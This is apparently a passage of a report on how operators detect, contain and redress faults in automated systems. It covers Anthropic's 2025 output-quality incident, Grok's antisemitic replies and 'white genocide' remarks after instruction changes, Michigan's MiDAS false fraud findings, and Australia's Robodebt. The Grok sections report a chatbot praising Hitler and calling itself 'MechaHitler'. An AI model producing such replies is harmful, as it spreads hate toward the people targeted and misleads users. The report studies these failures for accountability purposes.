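In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. This exposed the third fault, a deeper one that the workaround had been hiding. The same question could then succeed once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. It also replaced the approximate calculation behind the fault with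 an exact one, which made the software slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, listed two faults as resolved on 9 September. But the fix for the first took up to another week to reach all of Anthropic's own platform, and on 12 September the company added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second. It closed the incident on 17 September. An operator should announce separately when a fix starts to go out and when every user has it.

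### Grok's offensive replies

Grok answers questions on the social network X when users mention its account. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page that reproduces xAI's statement, attributes this to an update that added old instructions to Grok's usual ones. The old instructions included not being afraid to offend people and reflecting the tone of the post it was answering.

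The update went live at about 11pm on 7 July, and xAI disabled Grok's replies 16 hours and 13 minutes later. Staff saw bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so at least three hours passed between detection and containment. They ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible, but they did not need to know this to disable the replies.

xAI then deleted the instructions and tested the system again, partly by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. That is the right kind of test, although the statement does not give the number of trials. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI published the explanation late on Friday, 11 July.

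The company's usual tests focus on new versions of the language model, but this fault came from other software. A day after the statement, Musk complained about the underlying model, which seems to contradict that explanation. Both explanations may be partly right, because the instructions could have drawn out views the model had learned in training.

The onset date is also uncertain. Daily Dot reports that users found strange replies dating back to 5 July, two days before the faulty update. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes another change over that holiday weekend, when xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If any of the earlier replies broke the same standard, either the onset was before the faulty update or a separate series of violations had already begun.

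xAI's statement describes a departure from intended behaviour and from Grok's "core values", but cites no written rule that the July replies broke. In May 2025, by contrast, the company said that a change to Grok's prompt had violated its internal policies. After that change, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports that xAI promised to review every prompt change and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

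The July incident was not a recurrence of the May violation by the strict definition, because different instructions caused it. But in both cases, no check stopped unsuitable instructions from reaching the live chatbot. An operator that looks only for the same fault would miss this connection. The promised review may also have covered prompt changes but not other software that could add instructions.

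Another problem followed within days. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the newer Grok 4 searched the internet when users asked for its surname. It found a popular joke about the earlier incident, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and repeated the name. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and later added the words "even when asked". A repaired system can thus produce the same output for a new reason, in this case because its search found publicity about the first incident.

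### Michigan's false findings of fraud

None of the three companies' accounts mentions compensation. A chatbot's bad answer often leaves no decision to reverse, but automated decisions about benefits can leave people with debts. The best-documented cases come from systems that predate modern AI models. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) searched unemployment claims for fraud and, from October 2013 to August 2015, could decide cases without staff involvement.

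One common mistake was averaging a claimant's wages over the whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. If the agency spreads her wages over all 13 weeks, she appears to have earned $500 a week while claiming. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), this averaging accounted for 72% of the 6,872 findings that staff had reversed that year by May. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

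In August 2017 the agency finished reviewing 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that staff reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. Human involvement may have lowered the error rate, but the two groups probably contained different cases, and 44% is still very high. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 findings overall, or 70%.

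An often quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases at that stage. The first cases in a look-back review may not resemble the rest, so an operator should not treat the error rate in those cases as final.

These rates count false findings of fraud, and some of those wrongly accused still owed money. The agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone. The distinction mattered because fraud penalties could reach four times the original amount.

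### Warnings before the agency acted

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman on 3 December 2014 that he owed $19,910 for benefits, penalties and interest. He objected within the time limit and sent information, but the agency took his tax refund on 16 June 2015. It cancelled the finding on 30 September, 301 days after issuing it, and later returned the money. His objection counts as a detection under the definition used here, so nearly all of those 301 days were correction latency.

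There were also signs of a wider problem. Government Technology described records indicating that officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before August 2015. In February 2016, FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* reported that judges had upheld only 8% of the agency's misrepresentation findings they heard. People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, but a rate that low should have led to a review.

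| Date | Event | Time since October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2014 | Officials should have known of a data problem | Under 10 months |
| August 2015 | The agency stops fraud decisions by computer alone | 22 months |
| August 2017 | The agency completes its review and is paying refunds | 46 months |
| July 2022 | The state supreme court allows claims for damages | 105 months |
| January 2024 | A court gives final approval to a settlement | 123 months |

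If officials did have the necessary information by August 2014, fewer than ten of the 123 months came before detection. At least another year passed before containment, and more than eight years after that before the settlement was approved. A better monitor would have done little to shorten most of this delay.

### Repayment in Michigan

Reversing a finding and repaying money are separate steps. By May 2017, only 13% of the cases the agency had reversed that year required a refund, for a total of $722,093, because it had often collected nothing. By August it was refunding more than $20.8 million across the whole review.

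A class action filed in 2015 sought further compensation for people whose money the agency had seized. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024, with payments expected by the end of March. But in July the court was still waiting for documents from 377 people who might qualify, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024).

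Carr (2024) explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 people were to share the settlement money. The average share was about $6,700 before any legal costs, and the number of recipients was equal to only about 6% of the 49,910 people in the agency's review. The settlement covered only people whose property was seized on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2023). The state supreme court had ruled in 2019 that people had six months from the first time they lost property to file a claim.

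The settlement therefore excluded the people whose money the agency took first, although they could still receive refunds through the review. Slow notification makes this problem worse. Teddy Broe, another plaintiff, missed the deadline to object and told the agency this was because its earlier messages had not reached him. In April 2016, FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* reported that auditors wanted the agency to explain its fraud accusations more clearly. An operator that finds a violation can reduce such losses by contacting everyone affected and agreeing not to enforce time limits that expired before it notified them.

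### Robodebt and an unlawful rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar arithmetic. From July 2015, the government compared what welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records, and spread that income evenly over fortnights to calculate debts. The Royal Commission into the scheme found in its July 2023 report that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this averaging was inconsistent with social security law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals also rejected such debts.

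The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. That month it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated this way was invalid. Repayments began in July 2020. When the court approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had no legal basis for claiming at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation.

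Averaging was the government's own rule, so the defect was in the policy, as with the retailer's $200 limit. Comparing individual debts with the rule could not have revealed that the rule was unlawful, but the legal warning came before the government first used it. Robodebt and MiDAS are well known partly because they went uncorrected for so long, so they don't show how long redress usually takes.
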